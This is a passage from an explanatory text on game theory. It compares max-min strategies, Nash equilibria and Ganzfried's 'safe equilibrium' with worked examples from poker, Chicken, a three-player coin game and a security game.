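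Johanson and colleagues' poker results support this too, since the near-equilibrium program beat all seven of the others. But equilibrium play gives up the most against weak opponents. The program won more than half as much as the best responses did against the three programs that were hardest to exploit, and about 4% as much against the weak programs A60 and A80.

The restricted response to A60 had a higher average than the near-equilibrium program, although it lost to four of the eight opponents, including the near-equilibrium program. The restricted response would therefore do better in a tournament scored by total chips, but worse in one scored by matches won.

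An agent also doesn't need low exploitability to win. Davis (2015) cites extensive evidence that exploitability can correlate poorly with results against a variety of opponents, because it doesn't measure how likely an opponent is to find the worst case. KataGo is an extreme example, since it beats the best human players but loses almost every game to an adversary trained against it. A developer could reasonably accept that weakness if they expect only ordinary human opponents, but not if they expect opponents to search for weaknesses.

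### When players' interests are not opposed

So far, the worst that could happen to a player who chose the max-min strategy was to win less than possible. Outside two-player zero-sum games, the max-min strategy may not be an equilibrium strategy at all, and an equilibrium strategy may guarantee very little. Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach a single-lane bridge. Each cell shows the first driver's payoff and then the second's:

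| | Second swerves | Second goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **First goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The max-min strategy is to swerve, which guarantees at least −1. But if both drivers swerve, either driver would gain by going straight instead, so this isn't an equilibrium. In the only mixed equilibrium, both swerve with probability 0.9, and each has an average payoff of −0.1. If the other driver always goes straight, a driver using that mixture gets 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.9 on average, which is worse than the −1 that swerving guarantees.

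The proof for zero-sum games assumed that an opponent's best response is also the worst response for the player. In Chicken, the worst response to a driver who goes straight is to go straight too, but the opponent then loses 10. Drivers also can't take their strategies from different equilibria. In one equilibrium only the first driver goes straight, and in another only the second does. If each driver follows the equilibrium they prefer, both go straight and crash.

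With three players, the equivalence can fail even if the payoffs always add up to zero. Suppose three people each show heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, that person pays 1 to each of them. If all three match, nobody pays. The first player's payoffs are:

| | Others both show heads | Others differ | Others both show tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| **Tails** | −2 | 1 | 0 |

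Everyone showing heads is an equilibrium, because anyone who switched would lose 2. But always showing heads has a worst-case payoff of −2, when the others both show tails. Choosing at random guarantees −1, the most any strategy can guarantee. This is still below the equilibrium payoff of 0, because the other two players can both gain at the first player's expense. Training for the best worst case therefore means preparing for two opponents who act as a team, even if they have not agreed to do so.

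### Safe equilibrium

Ganzfried proposes a compromise for these games. In a safe equilibrium, each opponent minimises the player's payoff with some probability ε and otherwise plays a best response. In Chicken, an opponent minimises the player's payoff by always going straight. If ε is above 0.1, a crash is likely enough that the player should always swerve. If ε is below 0.1, the mixture that swerves 90% of the time remains one of the solutions.

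Sometimes the answer lies between the two. Ganzfried gives a security game in which a defender protects one of three targets and an attacker chooses one to attack:

| Defender's strategy | Probability of defending each target | Worst-case payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.31, 0.47, 0.22 | −3.06 |
| Safe equilibrium, ε between 0.314 and 0.569 | 0.44, 0.37, 0.19 | −1.77 |
| Max-min | 0.61, 0.01, 0.37 | −0.96 |

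Ganzfried considers max-min play far too conservative in general, but it is the better choice in this example. The defender's expected payoff in the Nash equilibrium is also −0.96, and the max-min strategy guarantees that amount whatever the attacker does.

A safe equilibrium always exists, but it doesn't guarantee a particular worst-case payoff. The developer also has to choose ε, and for any fixed ε below 1, finding a safe equilibrium is PPAD-hard, as is finding a Nash equilibrium. Ganzfried's exact method took 0.7 seconds on average for two players with 20 strategies each, but almost eight minutes for three players with five each.
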